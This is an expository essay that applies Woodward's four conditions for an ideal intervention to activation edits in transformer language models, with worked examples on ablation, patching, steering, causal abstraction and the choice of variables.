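# Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention, applied to edits of neural network activations

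## The definition of an ideal intervention and the edits it is applied to

Interventionism is a theory of causation on which X causes Y when some suitable manipulation of X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward gave the theory its best-known form in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which sets out four conditions that a manipulation must meet to count as an ideal intervention. Researchers use similar reasoning when they experiment on language models. A language model predicts the next word of a text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of steps. A researcher changes some of these numbers partway through, sees the prediction change, and concludes that the numbers helped cause the prediction. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what else the edit changed and how the researcher chose the edit, and Woodward's conditions cover both.

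### Causes as handles

If C causes E, then someone who can change C in the right way can change E. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward observes that statisticians and experimental scientists have long found this idea congenial. Philosophers were less receptive and had two standard objections. First, manipulating something already means causing it to change, so defining causation in terms of manipulation looks circular. Second, no one can manipulate many causes, such as the moon's gravity, which moves the tides.

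Most of the difficulty lies in specifying what "in the right way" means. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's dial and also brings on a storm, so the dial predicts the storm, but pushing the needle doesn't cause one. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory on this contrast, in which X causes Y if the two stay correlated when a free agent brings X about. Woodward objects that the agent's freedom doesn't help. An experimenter could look up the air pressure and then freely choose to set the dial to match. The dial would still predict storms without causing them, because the experimenter's choice depends on the air pressure.

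A second example fails for a different reason. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but they recover faster anyway because being treated does them good (the placebo effect). Even if the experimenter picks the patients by coin toss, so that the choice depends on nothing relevant, taking the drug and recovering remain correlated, because giving the drug affects recovery by a route other than the drug's chemistry.

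So the change has to be "surgical", in the usual metaphor: if Y changes, it changes only because X did.

### Woodward's four conditions

The definition concerns three variables. X is the candidate cause, Y is the candidate effect, and I, the intervention variable, is whatever brings about the change in X. The philosopher Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, reproduces Woodward's wording in full. Put more plainly, I counts as an intervention variable for X with respect to Y exactly when it meets all four of these conditions:

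- I1: I causes X. In symbols, I → X.
- I2: I acts as a switch for X's other causes. For certain values i, setting I = i makes X depend on I alone, so that X = g(i) whatever values the other causes take.
- I3: Every directed path from I to Y goes through X. A directed path is a chain of arrows running from cause to effect.
- I4: I is statistically independent of every variable Z that causes Y along a path that avoids X. In symbols, I ⊥ Z.

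An intervention is then the event of I taking one of these values and thereby fixing X at some value x.

Woodward exempts two kinds of variable from I3. Variables between X and Y may change when X does, and so may variables between I and X, provided that they affect Y only through X. I3 rules out a manipulation that also changes other causes of Y by a route that does not pass through X. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed. The drug trial breaks I3. The experimenter who consults the air pressure breaks I4, because the choice of dial setting is correlated with the pressure even though it has no effect on it.

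Woodward thinks I can be correlated with another cause of Y for no causal reason, so a ban on shared causes could not replace I4. His earlier definition, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), already excluded any cause of I that affects Y by another route, but he added a separate clause to rule out such correlations. He writes that this clause would be unnecessary if every correlation had a causal explanation.

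Woodward defines causes in terms of interventions. Relative to a set of variables V, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, with every other variable in V held fixed. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes links X to Y and an intervention on X changes Y with every variable off that chain held fixed. The total effect of X on Y is the change that interventions on X produce through all routes together, and the direct effect is the change that remains when the variables in between are held fixed. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, warns that an intervention may be good for finding one of these effects and poor for finding the other.

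The conditions use the word "cause" freely, so they cannot reduce causation to something else. Woodward accepts this and denies that the circle is vicious. To find out whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, an experimenter needs to know how I works and what else affects Y. The experimenter does not need to know whether X affects Y, which is the point of running the experiment. Nor does the definition mention human beings, and a natural process with the right causal history would qualify. (Woodward offers all this as a definition of causation, and some would reply that a definition is not a rule of method.)

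The phrase "with respect to Y" matters because an intervention can be ideal for one effect and not for another. In the drug trial, suppose that the patients' expectations affect their recovery but not the concentration of the drug in their blood. Handing over the pill is then a defective intervention on drug intake with respect to recovery, but a good one with respect to blood concentration.

Not everyone keeps all four conditions, and I2 is the one most often changed or dropped. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, distinguishes hard interventions, which override every other cause of X, from soft ones, which influence X while its ordinary causes continue to act. He adopts a version of I2 that soft interventions can satisfy, and notes that Woodward has accepted both versions in later work. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*,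 omit I2, arguing that the theory works without it. Dong merges I2 with I1 and so lists three conditions.

### The encyclopedia's list and Pearl's operator

Woodward's encyclopedia entry has a different list of conditions, M1 to M4, which he attributes to his 2003 book and to work with Christopher Hitchcock. The two lists contain nearly the same requirements but group them differently.

| *Making Things Happen* | Encyclopedia entry | Difference |
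|---|---|---|
| I1 and I2: I causes X and cuts it off from its other causes | M1: I is the only cause of X | M1 merges the two conditions and leaves no room for soft interventions |
| I3, first part: I does not cause Y directly | M2: I does not directly cause Y by a route that misses X | None of substance |
| I3, second part: I does not cause Y's other causes | M4: I leaves the values of Y's other causes unchanged | I3 concerns causal paths, M4 concerns values |
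| I4: I is independent of Y's other causes | M3: nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that misses X | M3 covers shared causes, I4 covers correlation from any source |

The last two rows could matter in practice. An experimenter who discards some trials after seeing their outcomes can create a correlation between I and another cause of Y, although the two have no common cause. This violates I4 but not M3. Gebharter and Sekatskaya use something close to the contrast between paths and values to weaken the definition. They replace I3 and I4 with the single requirement that I's taking its value is not accompanied by a change in any cause of Y that lies off the path through X. A manipulation could then have a second route to Y in the causal model and still qualify, as long as nothing along that route changes.

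Both lists differ from Judea Pearl's notion of intervention, which is the most familiar one in computer science. Pearl represents a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable, of the form Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ). Paᵢ stands for the "parents" of Xᵢ, its direct causes within the model, and Uᵢ for the influence of everything the model leaves out. Each equation is a separate mechanism that one could disrupt without changing the others. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

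Observing that X = x differs from setting X to x. If X is the barometer dial and Y the storm, then P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y), because the dial reading gives information about the air pressure. But P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y), because under the new equation the dial no longer depends on the pressure.

Correlations alone do not determine which equations a modeller should write down. Woodward gives an example with two equations, Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, in which X affects Z both directly and through Y. Substituting the first into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The first equation paired with this new one has exactly the same solutions as the original pair, so the two systems imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. They differ in what they imply about experiments, because an intervention on Y changes Z in the original system but not in the rewritten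 one.

Pearl's operator does not describe how X came to equal x. One can draw an extra arrow from a variable I into X, but the arrow adds nothing, so Woodward calls this a "setting" notion of intervention. The operator cannot represent the experimenter who peeks at the air pressure, because x is simply stipulated. Roughly, Pearl's operator defines the result that a clean experiment would give, and Woodward's conditions on I test whether a particular experiment was clean. Woodward also worries that bare setting does not reveal which side of an equation is the cause. An equation linking the moon's pull to the tides, for example, can be solved in either direction by plugging in values, as he remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*. This worry leads him to explore interventions that must be possible in some stronger sense.

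Pearl and Woodward also measure effects differently. Pearl's causal effect is the whole distribution of Y under do(X = x), which in the equation Y = aX + U includes the contributions of both X and U. Woodward prefers to take the value of Y when an intervention sets X to x and subtract its value when an intervention sets X to x′ in the same background circumstances. For the linear equation, this difference is a(x − x′), which doesn't depend on U. In a non-linear system, the difference can vary with the values of Y's other causes, so the size of an effect is defined only for a specified background. A language model is heavily non-linear, and its background is primarily the prompt.

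### A transformer as a system of equations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This running vector is the residual stream. The model then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Write h(k, t) for the residual stream at token position t after layer k. In a typical design the equations are:

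- h(0, t) = embedding of token t + a code for its position
- a(k, t) = Attention[N(h(k−1, 1)), …, N(h(k−1, t))]
- m(k, t) = MLP[N(h(k−1, t) + a(k, t))]
- h(k, t) = h(k−1, t) + a(k, t) + m(k, t)
- logits(t) = W · N(h(K, t)), where K is the last layer

Only the attention step moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head scores a "query" vector from position t against a "key" vector from every position up to t, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small conventional neural network that works on one position at a time. N is normalisation, which in a common version divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then rescales each coordinate by a learned constant. Changing one coordinate therefore rescales all the others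 before the next component receives them. The logits are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. Actual models vary, for instance in where they put the normalisation or how they encode position.

This is an unusually convenient causal model in Pearl's sense. Each vector is a variable, and the arguments of its equation are its parents. Once the prompt is fixed, there is no error term U, because chance enters only when the model draws a token from the final probabilities. The graph has no loops because, within a pass, later layers do not feed back into earlier ones and later positions do not influence earlier ones. A few lines of code can overwrite one variable and let the program compute everything downstream by its usual formulas. The code also specifies the equations, so researchers do not have to choose between rival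 sets that fit the same correlations. The effect Y is usually a logit, a difference between two logits, or the probability of a particular answer.

Because the fourth equation adds an attention head's output to the residual stream, that output remains there as one term of the sum from which the final step computes the logits. The head therefore has a direct effect on the logits. It also has indirect effects, since every later layer takes the same stream as input and may respond to what the head added. A measurement of the head's total effect includes both.

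### The formulas of the edits

An activation edit is any change to a network's internal values while it processes an input. The edit's site is the layer, token position and component where it happens. Here z(b) is the value the network would ordinarily compute at the site on the prompt of interest, called the base prompt b, and z′ is the value after the edit. In this notation, the common edits are short formulas.

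| Edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | z′ = 0 |
| Mean ablation | z′ = the average of z(x) over a set of inputs x |
| Resample ablation | z′ = z(r), where r is another input drawn at random |
| Activation patching | z′ = z(s), where s is a source prompt that the researcher has chosen |
| Subspace patch | z′ = z(b) + VVᵀ(z(s) − z(b)), where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one |
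| Directional ablation | z′ = z(b) − (v · z(b))v, where v is a direction of length one |
| Steering | z′ = z(b) + αv, where α sets the strength |

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the base activation is (3, 4), the source activation is (1, 10), and the chosen direction is the first axis. Patching gives (1, 10). A subspace patch replaces only the first coordinate and gives (1, 4). Directional ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4). In a real model, the chosen direction rarely lines up with a single coordinate, but the arithmetic is the same.

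Ablation, the oldest of these methods, resembles the study of brain lesions. The researcher disables a part and observes what the system can no longer do. The three versions of ablation differ in what they substitute for the part's output. Patching tests more specifically whether a component carries information that the model uses to answer a prompt. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The researcher runs the model on the France prompt and stores its activations, then runs the Germany prompt and replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the component evidently carries such information. Researchers also call this procedure causal tracing or interchange intervention, with small differences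 in usage.

One way to find a direction to edit along is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict some property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues used probes to edit activations in a method called iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, removed the part of the activation that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated these steps because several directions may encode the same property. This amounts to directional ablation along many directions.

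Steering pushes activations along a direction instead of removing that direction. Millière and Buckner describe an example from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from game transcripts. Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that encode whether a square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they pushed the representation of an empty square towards "the current player's", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

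In Pearl's terms, the first four edits in the table replace the equation for z with a value that does not depend on z(b), the base prompt's activation. The last three replace it with a new equation that still contains z(b).

Describing an edit in Woodward's terms also requires an intervention variable, I. The edit's formula is not enough to define I, which has to include the rule that decides when the researcher applies the edit and with what value. For an overwriting edit, it is natural to give I the value "off" on ordinary runs, when z follows its usual equation, and the value c on edited runs, when z = c. Resample ablation and patching then have the same arithmetic but different intervention variables. Both set z to an activation c from another run. In resample ablation that run is chosen at random, while in patching the researcher chooses it, often by writing a source prompt that matches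 the base prompt in all but one detail.

### How far the comparison has gone

The philosophers Millière and Buckner explicitly connect these edits to Woodward's theory. They introduce causation through his definition of a direct cause, and use it to argue that probes are weak evidence. They suggest that if block letters were thrown into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Likewise, a probe shows that information is present in a network, but one has to intervene to show that the network uses it.

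Their closest comparison concerns nullspace projection, which removes a property from an activation. They liken this removal to a hypothetical intervention that cuts the property's links to the system and leaves other mechanisms intact, and they treat the model's outputs before and after the removal as the two sides of an interventionist counterfactual. One of their cases is an experiment on BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in missing words. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the representation of a missing verb so that it wrongly encoded the verb as lying inside or outside a relative clause, and measured how often the model then predicted a verb with the wrong grammatical number.

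Millière and Buckner also discuss causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed in 2021. It treats both the network and a proposed algorithm as causal models, and pairs groups of variables in the network with single variables in the algorithm. Researchers then make matching interchange interventions on both and count how often the results agree. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the results always agree, and an approximate one otherwise.

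Millière and Buckner adopt Woodward's account of what a cause is, but they do not list the conditions that define an ideal intervention, I1 to I4, or check any edit against them. As part of their analogy, they say that nullspace projection leaves the activation's other meaningful dimensions intact, but they do not test this. They raise related worries elsewhere, noting that ablation is hard to interpret when a network spreads each feature over many neurons and requiring that an edit's effect not be explicable as mere perturbation. They also report a control from work by Belinda Li and colleagues, who edited a model's representation of beakers in a story so that two of them counted as empty, and found that the model's continuations of the story agreed with this more often. The same procedure gave negative results on a transformer of similar complexity with randomised weights, which is some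 evidence that the edit was not supplying the answer by itself.

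## Which variable the edit is meant to change

Each of Woodward's conditions refers to X, the variable the intervention is meant to change, so an edit to a network is ideal or defective only relative to a specified X. Researchers always specify the outcome, Y, because they have to measure it, but they often leave X vague. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) survey work on the internals of language models and complain that many studies never define their basic causal units. X could be a neuron, an attention head, a whole activation vector or a direction in activation space, and editing one of these usually changes some of the others too.

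Suppose X is the complete output of one attention head at one token position. Code that overwrites this vector changes exactly X. The edit causes the new value (I1), the head's inputs no longer affect it (I2), and any later changes in the network happen because X changed (I3). Only I4 remains open, since it depends on how the researcher decides when to apply the edit and with what value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) likewise classes setting a neuron to zero as a hard intervention on one coordinate. Anyone with a network's code can set its variables exactly, but as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, nobody can do this for the low-level variables of the weather, a brain or an economy.

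Most researchers want to show that an attention head carries a concept, such as which country the prompt is about, and that the model uses this concept to answer. X is then the concept, and the head's output vector may carry other information too. Replacing that vector with the head's output on another prompt changes the country, but it may also change information about the text's tone or grammar. If that information affects the answer, the edit is fat-handed with respect to the country, even though it is an ideal intervention on the vector.

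### Two features in one activation

A small example makes the difference exact. Let h be an activation with two coordinates that stores two features, with strengths a and b:

h = a·u + b·v, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8)

Earlier layers write the first feature by adding a multiple of u, and the second by adding a multiple of v. Later layers read the strengths back with dot products:

- a = (1, −0.75) · h
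- b = (0, 1.25) · h

The first reading gives 1 for u and 0 for v, and the second gives the reverse, so each picks out its own feature. The direction used to write a differs from the direction used to read it because u and v are not perpendicular. A layer that used u to read a would get a + 0.6b. Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable when a model stores more features than it has dimensions, because the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular.

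Suppose a researcher wants to learn what a does by setting it to 0. Initially, a = b = 1, so h = (1.6, 0.8). At least three edits could be described as "removing a".

| Edit | New h | a | b | As an intervention on a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | |
| Remove the part of h along u | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | Violates I2 |
| Remove the part of h along the reading direction of a | (0.96, 1.28) | 0 | 1.6 | Violates I3: fat-handed |
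| Subtract a·u | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | Ideal, provided that I4 holds |

Directional ablation with u, the direction that writes the feature, removes the part of h along u. That part is a + 0.6b, and the 0.6b term comes from the second feature, so the edit removes too much and leaves a = −0.6b. The feature no longer depends on its old causes, but it now varies with b, which violates I2's requirement that it depend on the intervention alone. On a prompt where b is 0, the edit works as intended.

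Removing the part of h along the reading direction sets a to 0 on every prompt, but it also changes b. Scaled to length one, the reading direction is (0.8, −0.6), and h contains 0.8 of it. Removing this part raises h's second coordinate from 0.8 to 1.28 and raises b to b + 0.6a, so the result also includes any effect of the change in b on the output.

Suppose the output is Y = a + 2b, with a = b = 1, so Y is 3 before any edit. Setting a to 0 without changing b would lower Y to 2. Removing the part of the activation along u lowers Y to 1.4, which overstates the effect of a by 60 per cent. Removing the part along the reading direction raises Y to 3.2, so a seems to lower the output when it actually raises it. If instead Y = b, then a has no effect on the output, but removing the part along the reading direction still changes Y from 1 to 1.6.

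Subtracting a·u avoids both errors, but it requires knowing both the reading direction, to measure a, and the writing direction u, to subtract the right vector. A linear probe trained to predict a estimates something like a reading direction. The average difference between activations on prompts that differ only in a estimates u. Steering requires only u, because adding αu raises a by α and leaves b unchanged. The direction that made a poor ablation is therefore a clean steering vector. Adding α times the scaled reading direction instead raises a by 1.25α and lowers b by 0.75α.

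Patching only the part of h along u has a similar flaw. If the source prompt has strengths a′ and b′, the patch sets a to a′ + 0.6(b′ − b). This equals a′ when the two prompts have the same b, which is a good reason to choose a source prompt that differs from the base prompt only in the feature under study.

These verdicts all depend on which variable is chosen as X. Removing the part along u is an ideal intervention on the first coordinate of h, since it sets that coordinate to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. Let c be the dot product of v with h, which equals 0.6a + b. The fat-handed edit sets a to 0 and leaves c at 1.6, so it would not count as fat-handed if the activation were described by a and c.

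The two descriptions also imply different causes of Y. If Y = b, then a is not a cause of Y relative to {a, b}. But substituting b = c − 0.6a gives Y = c − 0.6a, so a is a cause of Y relative to {a, c}, because changing a with c held fixed changes Y. Rewriting the equations has created a causal claim, much as it did in Woodward's example with X, Y and Z. The network's earlier layers can give a reason to prefer one description. If separate components write a and b, disabling the component that writes a leaves b at 1 but moves c from 1.6 to 1, so a and b have separate mechanisms but a and c do not.

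### Ambiguous manipulations

The first coordinate of h resembles total cholesterol, a well-known example from medicine. Total cholesterol is the sum of two main components, low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Dong imagines a trial in which diet keeps one group at a high total and another at a medium total, and the second group develops heart disease 20 per cent less often. This result does not show that lowering the total has this effect, because a medium total can consist of much LDL and little HDL or of moderate amounts of both, and these combinations affect the heart differently. Dong stresses that the problem would remain with perfect randomisation and no measurement error. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, who introduced the example in 2004, called such a manipulation ambiguous.

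Dong therefore distinguishes an ideal intervention from a well-defined one. An intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest has a reasonably definite size under conceivable ideal interventions and the available manipulation can reveal that effect. The same manipulation of total cholesterol could be well-defined for a different health outcome that LDL and HDL affect in the same way.

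Activation edits have the same ambiguity when a researcher describes the edited activations as a value of some coarser variable, even though the code always writes definite numbers. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units. One holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. Another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or zero. The third holds the sum of the two numbers, and the output is half the total of the three units. For the inputs 3 and 2, the units are 1, 0 and 5, and the output is 3.

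Geiger and colleagues simplify this network by dropping the third unit from the description, merging the other two, and replacing their values with a single bit, D, which is 1 if the first number is at least as large as the second. The simplified algorithm outputs the first number if D = 1 and the second otherwise. They present it as an exact abstraction of the network, and it describes every unedited run correctly. But suppose the base input is 3 and 2, the source input is 7 and 2, and we patch the two difference units. D is 1 on both inputs, so according to the algorithm the patch should do nothing. In the network, the units become 5, 0 and 5, and the output rises from 3 to 5. D leaves out the size of the difference, which affects the output, so "setting D to 1" is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to a medium level.

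A coarse variable is sometimes better than a fine one. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. Citing scarlet as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson card. Red is the better variable here because the shade does not affect the pecking. Similarly, a researcher may treat many activation vectors as one value of a concept if the effect under study is the same for all of them.

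### Higher-level variables and the amended definition

Total cholesterol also raises a difficulty with the definition of an intervention, because no one can change the total while holding both LDL and HDL fixed. Philosophers say that one property supervenes on others when it cannot change unless at least one of them does. On many accounts of the mind, a decision supervenes on the state of the brain. A concept that a network encodes also supervenes on activations. In the two-feature example, a = h₁ − 0.75h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of h, so a cannot change unless h₁ or h₂ changes.

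Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* sets out an argument that supervenience creates a problem for Woodward's 2003 definition. Let P1 be a brain state that causes a bodily movement, P2, and let M1 be a decision that supervenes on P1 without being identical to it. P1 causes P2 by a path that does not go through M1, so I4 requires an ideal intervention on M1 to be independent of P1. But P1 changes whenever M1 does, so no manipulation of M1 can meet this condition. Woodward counts a variable as a cause only if an ideal intervention on it is possible, so the argument concludes that decisions never cause movements.

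Leaving P1 out of the model does not help. Woodward defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables, but he does not define interventions that way, so an omitted cause still counts. Baumgartner considers making the definition of an intervention relative too, and finds the result worse. In a model of the barometer case without air pressure, the experimenter who peeks at the pressure would then be performing an ideal intervention, and the dial would count as a cause of storms.

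The argument also applies to networks. Subtracting a·u was the one clean way to set a to 0, but it works by changing h, and h causes the output. Under the 2003 wording, taken literally, neither this edit nor any other is an ideal intervention on a, which would mean that concepts cause nothing in a network.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed. A researcher who tests a drug does not try to vary its visible, large-scale properties while keeping its chemistry constant, and does not conclude from the impossibility of doing so that the drug is useless. Woodward accordingly amended two of the conditions. In Baumgartner's reconstruction they become:

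- I3*: every directed path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
- I4*: I is independent of every cause of Y, except for causes on such paths.

Woodward made a matching change to the definition of a cause. To test whether X causes Y, one holds other variables fixed, except those on which X or Y supervenes. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) states that an intervention on an upper-level variable is at the same time a change in whatever realises it at the lower level.

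The amended conditions classify the three edits sensibly. Subtracting a·u now qualifies, because the only other variable it changes is h, on which a supervenes. Removing the part along the reading direction is still fat-handed, because it also changes b, and neither a nor b supervenes on the other, since each can take any value regardless of the other's. However, b also supervenes on h. A researcher who hasn't considered b will see only that the edit affects the output through h, which the amended conditions allow, and will wrongly accept the edit. Applying the conditions correctly therefore requires knowing what else the activation carries.

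Conditions I3* and I4* do not remove the ambiguity in total cholesterol. Under them, a change in the total can be an ideal intervention even though LDL and HDL change with it. But that change may still have no definite effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on whether LDL or HDL changed.

Baumgartner doubts that the amended theory supports mental causation in the way its defenders hope. He compares a causal structure in which both the decision and the brain state cause the next event in the brain with one in which only the brain state causes it and the decision merely accompanies the brain state. The only experiment that could distinguish them would vary the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. Yet under the amended theory, the first structure is always the correct one. Baumgartner says this is either a substantial metaphysical claim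 that needs an argument or a convention about how to draw diagrams. Woodward accepts something close to the second reading, since he holds that two structures are not really different if they imply the same results for every possible manipulation.

Baumgartner also thinks the drug and cholesterol examples prove less than Woodward needs. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its components, so they cannot confound a test of its effects. Many philosophers who believe in mental causation hold that the mind is *not* reducible to the brain in this way. If they are right, it is unclear why the brain state could not be a confounder. Gebharter and Sekatskaya try to avoid this problem by weakening supervenience, so that the lower level fixes only the probabilities of the higher.

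This part of the dispute matters less for networks than for minds. If a researcher defines a concept as a function of activations, the concept is reducible by definition, and nobody needs to claim that it has causal powers beyond those of the activations. By Baumgartner's reasoning, the exemption is then harmless. Loosening supervenience doesn't help here, because the activations determine the concept's value exactly.

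### Parts and wholes

Claims about networks often relate a component to a process that contains it. For example, a researcher might knock out an attention head and report that this disrupted the model's retrieval of a fact. If "retrieval" means the whole process that leads to the answer, the head's activity is part of that process rather than a separate cause of it.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part's activity belongs to the mechanism of a larger activity. Roughly, it does if an ideal intervention on the part changes the whole, and an ideal intervention on the whole changes the part. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, points out that if Woodward's theory is right, Craver's test makes parts and wholes cause one another, yet there are strong arguments that causation between levels makes no sense. Romero resolves this conflict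 by denying that the interventions are ideal. He argues that they are fat-handed, because one manipulation changes both the part and the whole, and neither change causes the other.

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, develop this idea with an amplifier that has two transistors in series. Because the overall gain is just the sum of the two individual gains, turning up the first transistor raises the overall gain at the same instant. The distortion a listener hears, by contrast, comes afterwards and is an ordinary causal effect. A heat sink is also part of the amplifier, but it contributes nothing to the gain.

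But if every manipulation of a mechanism is fat-handed, it is hard to tell which parts belong to the mechanism. A manipulation might change the overall gain through one transistor and alter a heat sink as a side effect. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore ask for interventions that are "horizontally surgical", meaning they target exactly one variable at each level on which they operate. They argue that if such an intervention on a part also changes the whole, the part belongs to the mechanism.

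How hard the demand is to meet in a network depends on which levels one counts. Subtracting a·u changes one feature and, because u lies along an axis, only one coordinate. In a real model, a feature's direction usually has some component along nearly every coordinate, so the same edit changes one variable at the level of features but thousands at the level of neurons. Such an edit is surgical only if neurons are not counted among the variables.

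A logit comes later in the computation than an attention head and does not contain the head's output, so "this head raises the logit for Paris" is an ordinary causal claim. "This head causes the retrieval" may not be one, because the head's output may be part of the retrieval.

### How causal abstraction maps activations to concepts

Causal abstraction lets researchers state which concept they think an activation encodes, and test that claim. Geiger and colleagues call the claim an alignment. An alignment pairs each variable in an algorithm with a group of activations, and includes a map that translates those activations into a value of the variable. It puts the remaining activations, which correspond to nothing in the algorithm, in a group of "forgotten" variables.

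Exact abstraction requires that editing the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the edit, applying it to the algorithm and running the edited algorithm. In symbols, τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is the edit, ω translates edits and τ translates results.

Geiger and colleagues' main illustration is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, then whether those two answers are equal. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to implement this algorithm. They aligned four neurons of the first hidden layer to the first intermediate answer and four to the second. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. The alignment has to hold for all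 of them, for the 6,561 ways of combining a base input with one source input, and for the 531,441 ways of combining it with two, and it does.

In this kind of test, researchers run the network and the algorithm on the same input and stipulate that the activation encodes whatever value the algorithm computed, rather than inspecting the activation to decide what it means. They then test the stipulation by swapping activations between inputs. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values in the algorithm, the alignment fails immediately.

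The stipulation covers only activations that some input produces. An activation of all zeros, or one that a strong steering vector has pushed far from its usual range, may have no translation, in which case there is no fact about which value of the concept the edit set. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of edit produce activations outside the natural range, and argues that how harmful this is depends partly on the claim the researcher is making.

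If a researcher aligns all of h with the concept a and overlooks b, every swap also copies b from the source input. The outputs reveal the mistake only if b affects them and some base and source inputs differ in b.

When several concepts share the same neurons, sorting the neurons into groups cannot separate the concepts. Geiger and colleagues therefore first convert the activations to new coordinates. In their simplest example, two hidden units represent two binary inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the axes back gives one coordinate per input. A researcher can then overwrite one coordinate and undo the rotation.

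The same procedure produces the ideal edit in the two-feature example. Converting h to the pair (a, b), setting a to 0, and converting back gives h − a·u. A rotation cannot make this conversion, because rotated axes are always perpendicular and u and v are not. This limitation applies to methods that learn a rotation by training, whose reliability is separately disputed.

Translation also clarifies whether an edit satisfies I2. Subtracting a·u is a hard intervention on a, since it sets a to 0 whatever a's usual causes do. It does not look like a hard intervention on h, because the new vector still depends on the old one. Geiger and colleagues introduce a general class of operations, called interventionals, to cover such cases. An interventional takes the old equation for a variable and returns a new one, and under suitable conditions it amounts to a hard intervention on translated variables.

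### Whether the choice of variables is subjective

Causal methods start from a list of variables that someone has to choose, and some consider this choice irreducibly subjective. Before asking whether an attention head makes a model truthful, a researcher has to decide what counts as truthfulness and which activations to group together, and no theorem about causal graphs can settle either question. Epidemiologists have similarly objected that the question of whether obesity causes death has no clear meaning until someone specifies how people gain or lose the weight.

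Several philosophers' arguments lend this view some support. Dong calls variable choice highly pragmatic, and notes that the standard causal modelling framework assumes suitable variables without offering a procedure to check them. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's theory lacks effective constraints on which variables to use. High-level and low-level variables satisfy the theory's definition of a cause equally well, even though the theory has been popular partly because it seems to explain why biology and psychology can do without physics.

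In 2025 Sutter and colleagues showed that if the maps from activations to concepts can be arbitrarily complex, practically any network can be aligned with any algorithm. We then learn nothing about the network from finding an alignment. Researchers avoid this by allowing only simple maps, usually linear ones, but that restriction is a choice they make.

In slides for a talk, Woodward states that which level of variable is most appropriate is always an empirical matter that depends on how the system behaves, and that moving to a lower level does not always improve an explanation. Geiger and colleagues take a similar position on networks. They treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, and don't assume that concepts correspond to directions or any other particular kind of unit.

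The examples above support Woodward on much of this. One patch was enough to show, without relying on anyone's taste, that the single bit D was a poor description of the network that picks the larger number. If separate components write a and b, disabling one of them gives a reason to prefer the pair a and b to the pair a and c. A researcher can choose which question to ask, but not whether the chosen variables can vary separately or whether different activations with the same label have the same effect.

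Experiments do not always identify a single variable, though. If one component wrote both features at once, the reason for preferring b to c would no longer apply. The restriction to simple maps also needs a justification. One reasonable requirement is that later layers can read a concept about as easily as the researcher's map does, but this doesn't determine exactly how simple a map must be.

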